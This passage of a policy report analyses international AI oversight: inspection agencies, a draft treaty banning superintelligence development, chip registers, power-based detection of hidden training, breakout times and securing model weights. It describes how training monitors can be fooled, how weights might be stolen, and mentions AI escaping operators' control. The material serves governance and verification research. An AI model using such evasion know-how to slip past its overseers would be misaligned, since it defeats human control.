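Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the largest models. That would make the inspectors' job manageable, but a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still be dangerous after the threshold rose above that level. His case also depends on bigger runs continuing to produce better models. He acknowledges that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites. So this reply works for the largest training runs in the next few years, but becomes less reliable after that.

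Other critics say that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield answers that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and catching violations. He also notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, since Iran is also a member. But in North Korea and Iran, the agency's inspectors did better than its member states, which often failed to act on the inspectors' findings.

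The chip agreement is a better answer than the one Belfield gives. Suppliers would not need a Security Council vote to stop selling to a violator, so Russia and China could not veto the penalty. The penalty would work on most importers but have little effect on the United States, which designs the leading chips and would host the largest clusters. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking machines and manufacturing from the United States, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies, who rely on American protection, would do so.

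### The bodies and statements of 2026

By December 2026 governments and companies had produced four arrangements that resemble parts of an IAEA for AI.

| | Members | Legal force | Inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Treaty signed in July | None in the official summaries |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Voluntary | Evaluators inside each company |
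| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | Joint declaration | None; signatories will develop common evaluations |
| Guterres's framework | None yet | None until states adopt it | "Independent oversight", with no details |

The World AI Cooperation Organization is the only intergovernmental body among these proposals. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the founders signed its agreement on 16 July in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. The United States is not a member. The Shanghai government's summary, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists safe and fair development among the aims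 but does not mention inspectors. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of developing countries. Those countries have more reason to want access to AI than to police it, so the organisation could take on the IAEA's role of promoting a technology but not its role of inspecting it.

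The Standards Authority would get much closer to the models. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Their plan, like Hassabis's proposal, is modelled on FINRA. But American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked the Authority's findings could leave.

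The Paris Call brought governments and companies together on 9 November, but in a weaker form. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. Canada published the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Developers also promised ways to interrupt their models, though the French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

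France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed Macron's Paris Call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Different approaches would make an international inspector's job harder, because inspectors need a common rule to check against.

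Guterres's call came two weeks later, at the end of a summit in Barbados. He proposed that countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss AI governance, but a Secretary-General cannot require states to admit inspectors. Of the four proposals, only his could bring the American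 and Chinese governments under the same rules, but it is the least developed.

### What inspection gains, and the race it leaves

Governments would give up less under inspection than under a monopoly. A country would have to admit inspectors and perhaps wait for approval before a large training run, but it would keep its companies, their models and most of the profits. It would also not have to trust a foreign host state to share technology that its economy or defence might depend on. Inspection is therefore much easier to negotiate, and governments can begin with a few checks and add more as they gain confidence. If the agency made a serious mistake, several independent developers would still exist to notice it.

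The same feature makes the agreement easy to break. A state that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips, the engineers and its latest model weights, so its breakout time might be close to zero. An agency that only tested whatever companies chose to build would give little warning unless the agreement also set limits like those the 2015 deal put on Iran's enrichment.

Competition would also continue. Suppose that each frontier training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a catastrophically dangerous model that the inspectors miss. Five companies that each complete one run a year would make 25 attempts in five years, with a total risk of

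1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22 per cent.

An exclusive project with one run a year would make five attempts over five years, for a risk of about 5 per cent. Inspectors of the five companies would have to miss dangerous models only a fifth as often to match that. This calculation understates the exclusive project's risk if its runs are larger or its managers less open to criticism, but it shows why good inspection of each model may not be enough when many companies are building them.

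Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investments sometimes increase the danger, because they encourage developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the same model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If an agency certified several leading companies to the same standard and did nothing else, they could remain closely matched, and each might take its certificate as permission to go faster.

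An agency could slow the race if it also had the power to refuse the next training run, and if the same limit applied to every leading developer. Under Belfield's proposal, national regulators would eventually have that power, but without China his agency could not apply the limit to every leading developer. The companies that signed the Paris Call did not agree on any shared limit.

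## Checking that nobody else trains: the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft so far of a limit that would apply to every developer. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, but its plan is almost the opposite of the "Eliezer plan" that Altman reportedly described to his staff, because it would bar everyone from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever did it. An exclusive project would need similar rules for everyone except itself, so the draft is a good guide to what a ban on other developers would involve.

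### Limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which other states could join later. The council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions.

| Training run | Rule |
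|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |

The main limit is the same as MAGIC's. It is slightly below the size of some strong 2025 models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by the middle of that year. Many of these have public weights, so no government could stop people from using them. The lower limit on further training would at least stop anyone from improving them much.

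Developers in the monitored band would give the Technical Body their code and data and could use only techniques on an approved list. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, the body could order a pause. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

A limit on FLOP is a substitute for banning only dangerous models. Such a ban would be better, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to make it work. The paper therefore proposes checking that chips are not carrying out large training runs, which would spare owners of ordinary computers any inspection.

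### Every cluster above sixteen chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, members would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

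The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where they exist. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could write chips off as scrap and run them elsewhere. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection linked them or they worked on the same task.

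The draft contains two timetables for finding and consolidating chip clusters. The treaty text gives members 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. In an appendix, the deadline is day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100s, day 10 for those above 1,000, day 100 for those above 100, and two years for the rest. The appendix seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

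### Sales records, inspectors and satellites

The search for chips would start with sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, so a few companies' records would show who bought most of the existing stock. If a buyer had received 5,000 chips and declared 3,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 2,000. These records already exist, and governments could start collecting them before agreeing on anything else. Under the draft, new chips would be tracked from the factory to the data centre.

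Sales records are much less useful for tracking chips that have changed hands illegally. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that shows how poor the information is. China is also developing its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors could see its records only if the Chinese government cooperated.

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the register, and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips. These measures would work with existing equipment, but they would not cover undeclared data centres. Iraq exploited the same gap in nuclear inspections when it built undeclared facilities.

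Satellites and electricity data help to fill that gap for large sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw

100,000 × 700 watts = 70 megawatts

before counting the cooling, and a site with that demand needs a substation and large power lines. It also gives off heat that infrared cameras can see. A government could bury the lines, but satellites would probably see the digging. It might also hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so the draft suggests sending inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

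These methods work today, but only for large clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find a cluster that small, inspectors would depend on sales records, undercover purchases and tips.

### Telling training from ordinary use

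Companies could keep running existing models for their customers, which is called *inference*. Inference and training use the same chips, so finding a data centre does not show what its owner is using it for. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity.

One approach is for inspectors to insist on slow cables between chips, which would make the chips unsuitable for training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could require slow cables now, but the safeguard would fail if someone learned to train well over slow connections.

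Another approach is to measure the electricity that chips use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of its activity. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector built to resist disguises caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases, even when it had no examples of that disguise.

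Relying on a detector that has learned to recognise particular disguises is risky, because a government with a secret programme will look for a new disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded what permitted work looks like on an H200 and flagged everything else. This method caught at least 99.9 per cent of hidden training samples. When the operator alternated between inference and training, the monitor detected all 188 training bursts, usually within seconds.

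The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them, inspectors would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

They could manage this by monitoring a random sample of chips and ignoring isolated alarms, because a large training run would use thousands of chips for weeks. But one alarm is very little evidence of the true alarm rate. The experiment also used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights.

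Cheating during setup is a more serious problem. Kimpson's monitor sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chip. Adding about 90 seconds of training to roughly 28 minutes of these recordings made the monitor miss every case of one form of disguised training. The usual remedy, testing the monitor with known training, would not have exposed the cheating, because the monitor still caught undisguised training almost every time. Inspectors would have to control the chip while they made the recordings, or make them on their own hardware and hope that the results carried over to the operator's chip.

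A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building is easier to install and protect. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

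Of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried, only varying the amount of calculation in each cycle by extreme amounts worked. Even then, a day of observation caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to get the same result. If that held for large runs, a month of training would take roughly two to four months. However, Kimpson and colleagues used a mathematical model of a data centre instead of measurements from a real one. Their software also works by detecting a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

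Future chips might record their own activity. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing controls that could resist a government trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years, and adding them to existing chips perhaps another year or two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that such controls reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them. The controls could show that every published model came from a declared training run, but a government could keep an illegal model secret.

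None of the methods for checking what chips are doing is ready to support a treaty by itself. The draft's fallback needs no new technology. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. A shutdown is easy to verify, but millions of people use the models those chips run, so governments would be under great pressure to accept a weak check instead.

### People who know

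A secret AI programme needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The draft agreement would give them protected channels for reporting, cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented them from using these channels, and offer asylum to them and their families. Whistleblowers can reveal programmes of any size, including ones that satellites would miss. In the case studies by Wasil and colleagues, defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to look for.

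Whistleblowing could work today, but it is unreliable. A small team of committed people might keep quiet, and a government that runs a secret programme is unlikely to protect someone who reports it. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but left this out of the draft, since governments might see the payments as bribes to their citizens.

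### How long a violator would need

At 40 per cent of their top speed, a thousand H100s would reach the ban in

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The next table repeats the calculation for other clusters. It includes 10^27 FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan, as a rough stand-in for a serious attempt at AGI. The last column lists the appendix's deadline for registering clusters above each size.

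| H100s | To 10^22 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP | To 10^27 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years | Two years |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 790 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 289 days | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, so their times are about two and a half times shorter. They estimate that 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned amount of training computation, 100 would need 117 days, and 1,000 would need just under 12 days. Most of the deadlines are slightly shorter than these times, so inspectors would find the chips before the owner could finish an illegal run. The exception is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could reach the banned amount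 within hours, but such a cluster is also the hardest to hide.

The table suggests that small hidden clusters matter less than they first appear to. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, but with today's methods it would be weaker than the best models already on sale. A thousand hidden chips would need 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The 10^27 column is only a guide, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. With present algorithms, though, a violator would need a very large cluster to build it soon.

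Many such clusters would be legal. A country with a million H100s running chatbots under inspection could expel the inspectors and reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Everyone would know, but would have only that month to react. The draft's dispute procedure could take up about a week of it, because the accused government would have five days to explain itself and, if the council then ordered an inspection, another 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

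Scher and colleagues considered requiring the destruction of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided to keep the chips because existing AI is useful. The Executive Council could limit the danger by capping production of new chips. They also mentioned switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft. Such switches would do more than better detection to prevent an open breakout, if neither side could remove them.

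### Three more years of better algorithms

These times assume that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take

10^24 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

in three years. Sixteen H100s could then reach it in 67 days instead of five years.

The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models up to 2023 and found that the requirement halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, and the two ends of that range give very different results after three years. The last row of the table adds a more pessimistic rate.

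| Improvement each year | FLOP for the same result after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^21 | 12 days |
| 10 times | 10^21 | 2 days |

In the two fastest cases, the training run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would not even have to report it. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would also have to find smaller clusters. After three years at the middle rate, the equivalent of today's 16-chip limit would be

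16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of an H100.

Every owner of a single H100 would then have to register it. In the appendix, Scher and colleagues don't expect this ever to happen. They also fear that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

Progress under a ban may be slower than the past rate, which reflects the work of thousands of researchers who could test their ideas on large clusters. Some of their improvements may also help only in large training runs. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during the ban could make the thresholds obsolete before inspectors noticed.

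### Banning the research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots, would remain unrestricted if it did not make general AI more capable.

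These rules on research depend on monitoring people, because inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips. Members would interview researchers who used to work on the restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Monitoring that many people is manageable, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

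The restrictions would probably slow research a lot, since most scientists want a legal job and a chance to publish. They would be much less effective against a government that secretly employed a few dozen researchers. Those researchers could look for better algorithms with a small number of chips and use a large cluster only when they had found something worth training.

AI could also do some of this research. Scher and colleagues admit that it is harder to check whether an existing model is doing dangerous work than whether someone is training a new one. They thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research very far. This assumption is likely to be the first in the draft to become outdated. If it proves wrong, inspectors would have to examine what people ask their models to do, which would be far more intrusive than measuring electricity.

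### A veto on inspections but not on air strikes

A member that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then other members could watch it and search vehicles leaving it. A country would face at most 20 such visits a year.

The voting rule considerably weakens challenge inspections. Each one needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries whose secret programmes would matter most, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But inspections that the main suspects can block are not much more useful than the Security Council's power to punish countries, which its permanent members can veto when they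 are the target.

After finding a violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend *protective actions*. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members are supposed to use force only as a last resort and in proportion to the danger, and to stop once it has passed.

A member could take protective action on credible evidence without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could also block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The United States could therefore lawfully bomb a suspected site in China even if China had refused to let American inspectors visit it. The draft would be safer if getting an inspection were easier than justifying an attack.

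The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Members therefore don't have to argue about intentions, which the American consultants of 1946 also wanted to avoid. But a fairly modest training run could become grounds for a strike, with the requirement of proportionality as the only safeguard.

The same rules would apply to countries that had never joined. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though these countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members might then impose sanctions, and later use force. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

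Enforcement against outsiders would soon become essential. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Denying chips to outsiders could lengthen that period and would work well against countries that import them.

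Force is a much less reliable answer. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement might still retaliate. The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Few governments would risk bombing a nuclear-armed country, so the agreement probably needs all the nuclear powers as members.

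The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes left doubt about Iran's uranium, and an attack on a data centre could leave similar doubt about a model's weights. The attack would destroy the chips, but the owner might already have copied the weights to another site.

### Leaving early

The draft allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the NPT, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. During that time the departing member would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country therefore could not build up an AI industry as a member and then lawfully leave with it. But a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips, and the other members would again have to decide whether to use force.

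Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal and does not ask the departing country to give up its chips, because Finke worries more about a rival outside the agreement. If that rival bought enough chips to match the members, it might build a data centre in as little as four months, the fastest construction time so far, and members bound for a full year could fall behind. The shorter period makes sense if members can't stop outsiders, but in that case the ban has already failed in its main purpose. If members can stop outsiders, the draft's longer period is better, and Finke accepts that the agreement should have no withdrawal clause if there is no serious outside rival.

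### A joint project as the way out

A ban also needs a way to end once it has achieved its goal. None of the eight earlier arms-control and environmental agreements Finke examined set out conditions for this. They mostly deal with members that want to leave before the goal is reached.

The ban could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. It could also end after a period without serious AI accidents. But a lack of accidents under a ban would not show that development without one was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but governments would have to agree on what counts as progress.

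Finke's own proposal is an organisation that would spend five years writing the conditions. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the ban for two years or end it. This gives a government that wants to resume the race a reason to reject every set of conditions. Finke suggests that the agreement of some members might be enough, but that would help only if they were the right members.

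Finke also considers making the creation of a joint AI project a condition for relaxing the ban, one of several ideas that Scher and colleagues include. The ban would end only for the project, resulting in the monopoly model.

Finke rates this condition high on verifiability, medium on how well it tracks the danger, and low on national sovereignty and precedent. The high rating applies only to verifying whether a project exists. Scher and colleagues want a project that "proceeds with due caution", which is much harder to verify. The project would still have to decide when it was safe to build something more powerful, and governments might hesitate to create an organisation stronger than any of them. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

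A joint project would also make the ban on outsiders harder to maintain. Its researchers would presumably look for better training methods, which the ban forbids everyone else to do. If one of their discoveries leaked, an outsider could do more with a small hidden cluster, and the limits would have to be lowered. Lowering them before a leak would be safer, but it would reveal to every government roughly how much the project had learned.

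## Securing the only developer: theft, seizure and loss of control

If a ban on outside development worked, the exclusive project would hold the only copy of the most capable AI in the world. A foreign government could steal the model weights, the host state could take over the building, or the AI could escape its operators' control. Protecting against one threat can weaken protection against another. For example, giving each partner a way to restrain the host state also gives spies more targets.

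### What the Manhattan Project kept secret, and from whom

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project to show that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret", and they say it was kept secret from 1942 to 1946. The end date is wrong, since President Truman announced the project on 6 August 1945 and the government published a technical account within a week. More importantly, the Soviet Union had by then known about the project for years.

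Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford without knowing their purpose. Soviet intelligence needed only a few people at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, began passing information to the Soviets in 1941. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a group of British scientists and worked on implosion, the method that sets off a plutonium bomb. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the weapon. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, had separately offered to spy for the Soviets, and an army machinist, David Greenglass, supplied sketches of components. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so the Soviets could check one report against the other.

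The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages. Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union vary, but one or two years is common.

The Manhattan Project therefore supports a much narrower claim about secrecy, because it hid its purpose from the public and its progress from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which had sympathisers among the scientists. The army also limited what each group of researchers knew about the others' work, as MAGIC would. This worked least well at Los Alamos, the centre of the project, because Oppenheimer thought his scientists needed to discuss each other's problems.

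An AI laboratory would have less margin for error. The Soviet Union needed four years to test a bomb after Fuchs described one, but a government with enough chips could use stolen weights at once.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gave laboratories and governments a common scale for this problem. It draws on interviews with about 30 specialists and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually stop.

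| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
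| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The output limit at SL4 makes use of the size of the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and its connection can carry only 100 kilobytes a second, copying it out would take

2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^5 = 2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 231 days.

Guards would have months to notice the theft, and legitimate users could still receive plenty of text. Some of RAND's specialists thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use. The measure also cannot protect ideas, since a better training method might fit on a few pages. A follow-up RAND report covers such insights separately and identifies 44 ways to steal them.

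In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the top security levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Laboratories seem to have made moderate progress since then. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about SL3 in 2026. It also describes a report that someone gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, though this does not mean that anyone copied the model's weights. These estimates come from people outside the companies. If they are right, a leading state would not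 have to make a laboratory its top priority to breach its security. RAND defines SL4 as the first level that should stop the standard operations of such states, which can each carry out more than 100 a year.

### What SL5 would demand

Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the laboratories. The group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, with up to $1 billion to spend over several years and access that a state has built up over decades.

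Under the draft, the laboratory's network would have no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run. The rooms would generally have no windows, and shielding would stop radio signals from escaping. Staff would enter through double doors that prevent anyone from following them in, and even those with the highest clearance could not be there alone.

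The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Governments that founded an exclusive project in an emergency could not put this security in place quickly. One part may not be available at all, because nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks.

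Staying offline would suit some versions of the project better than others. MAGIC could do so and share its scientific results after vetting them. But Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would sell access to some of its models over the internet. RAND doubts that ordinary commercial security can protect a connected system from a determined state. The project could sell access to its weaker models and keep the strongest offline, but outside countries would then get less for obeying the ban.

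### The host state is already inside

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It also lists military takeover as a route to the weights, and warns that they are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power within its borders. A laboratory that met every requirement of SL5 could still be unable to stop a government that can arrest its guards from taking the weights.

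The host government may be able to shut other members out of the project with an order, without using force. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a way around their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. If an exclusive project in the United States had nine member states, the same order would shut out eight of them. The US government has restricted even close allies. Until 11 October it blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports.

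Forethought would guard against a takeover by putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States, adding kill switches, and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders.

Forethought's draft treaty doesn't mention the kill switches or the divided weights. It puts half of the computing power in the United States and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the United States is a founding member, this wording would let it host all of the computing power.

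Distributing the data centres would also make SL5 harder to reach. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict each weight enclave to one facility and require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. They accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. In that case, the founders would have to train each model at a single site, and the host could seize the complete weights at the end of the run, before the founders had divided them. Founders could take turns hosting the training, but each would then need a site large enough for the biggest runs.

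### Any two out of three, any six out of nine

To divide control of a model, the project would encrypt the weights and split the key among its members. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to do this in 1979. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project picks a random number, say 4, and draws the line

y = 7 + 4x.

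The three countries receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third countries can combine their shares to calculate the slope, (19 − 11) ÷ 2 = 4, and then the key, 11 − 4 = 7. The first country cannot do this alone, because many lines pass through its point. For example, if the key were 3, a slope of 8 would give it the same share. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a country from learning anything about the key from its share alone.

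Forethought's rule requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. A straight line would not be enough for this. The project would use a curve with five random coefficients,

y = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵,

which takes six points to pin down. Five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing. The United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would be exactly one share short. The other eight founders, by contrast, could unlock the model without the United States.

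The project could choose a different threshold, but any choice involves a trade-off.

| Founders needed to unlock the weights | Founders who can block by refusing | Shares the project can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

A higher threshold forces a thief to steal more shares, but it also lets a smaller group of founders paralyse the project. If all nine shares were needed, losing one would make the model permanently unusable. Requiring six of the nine seems a sensible compromise.

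### A running model is an unlocked one

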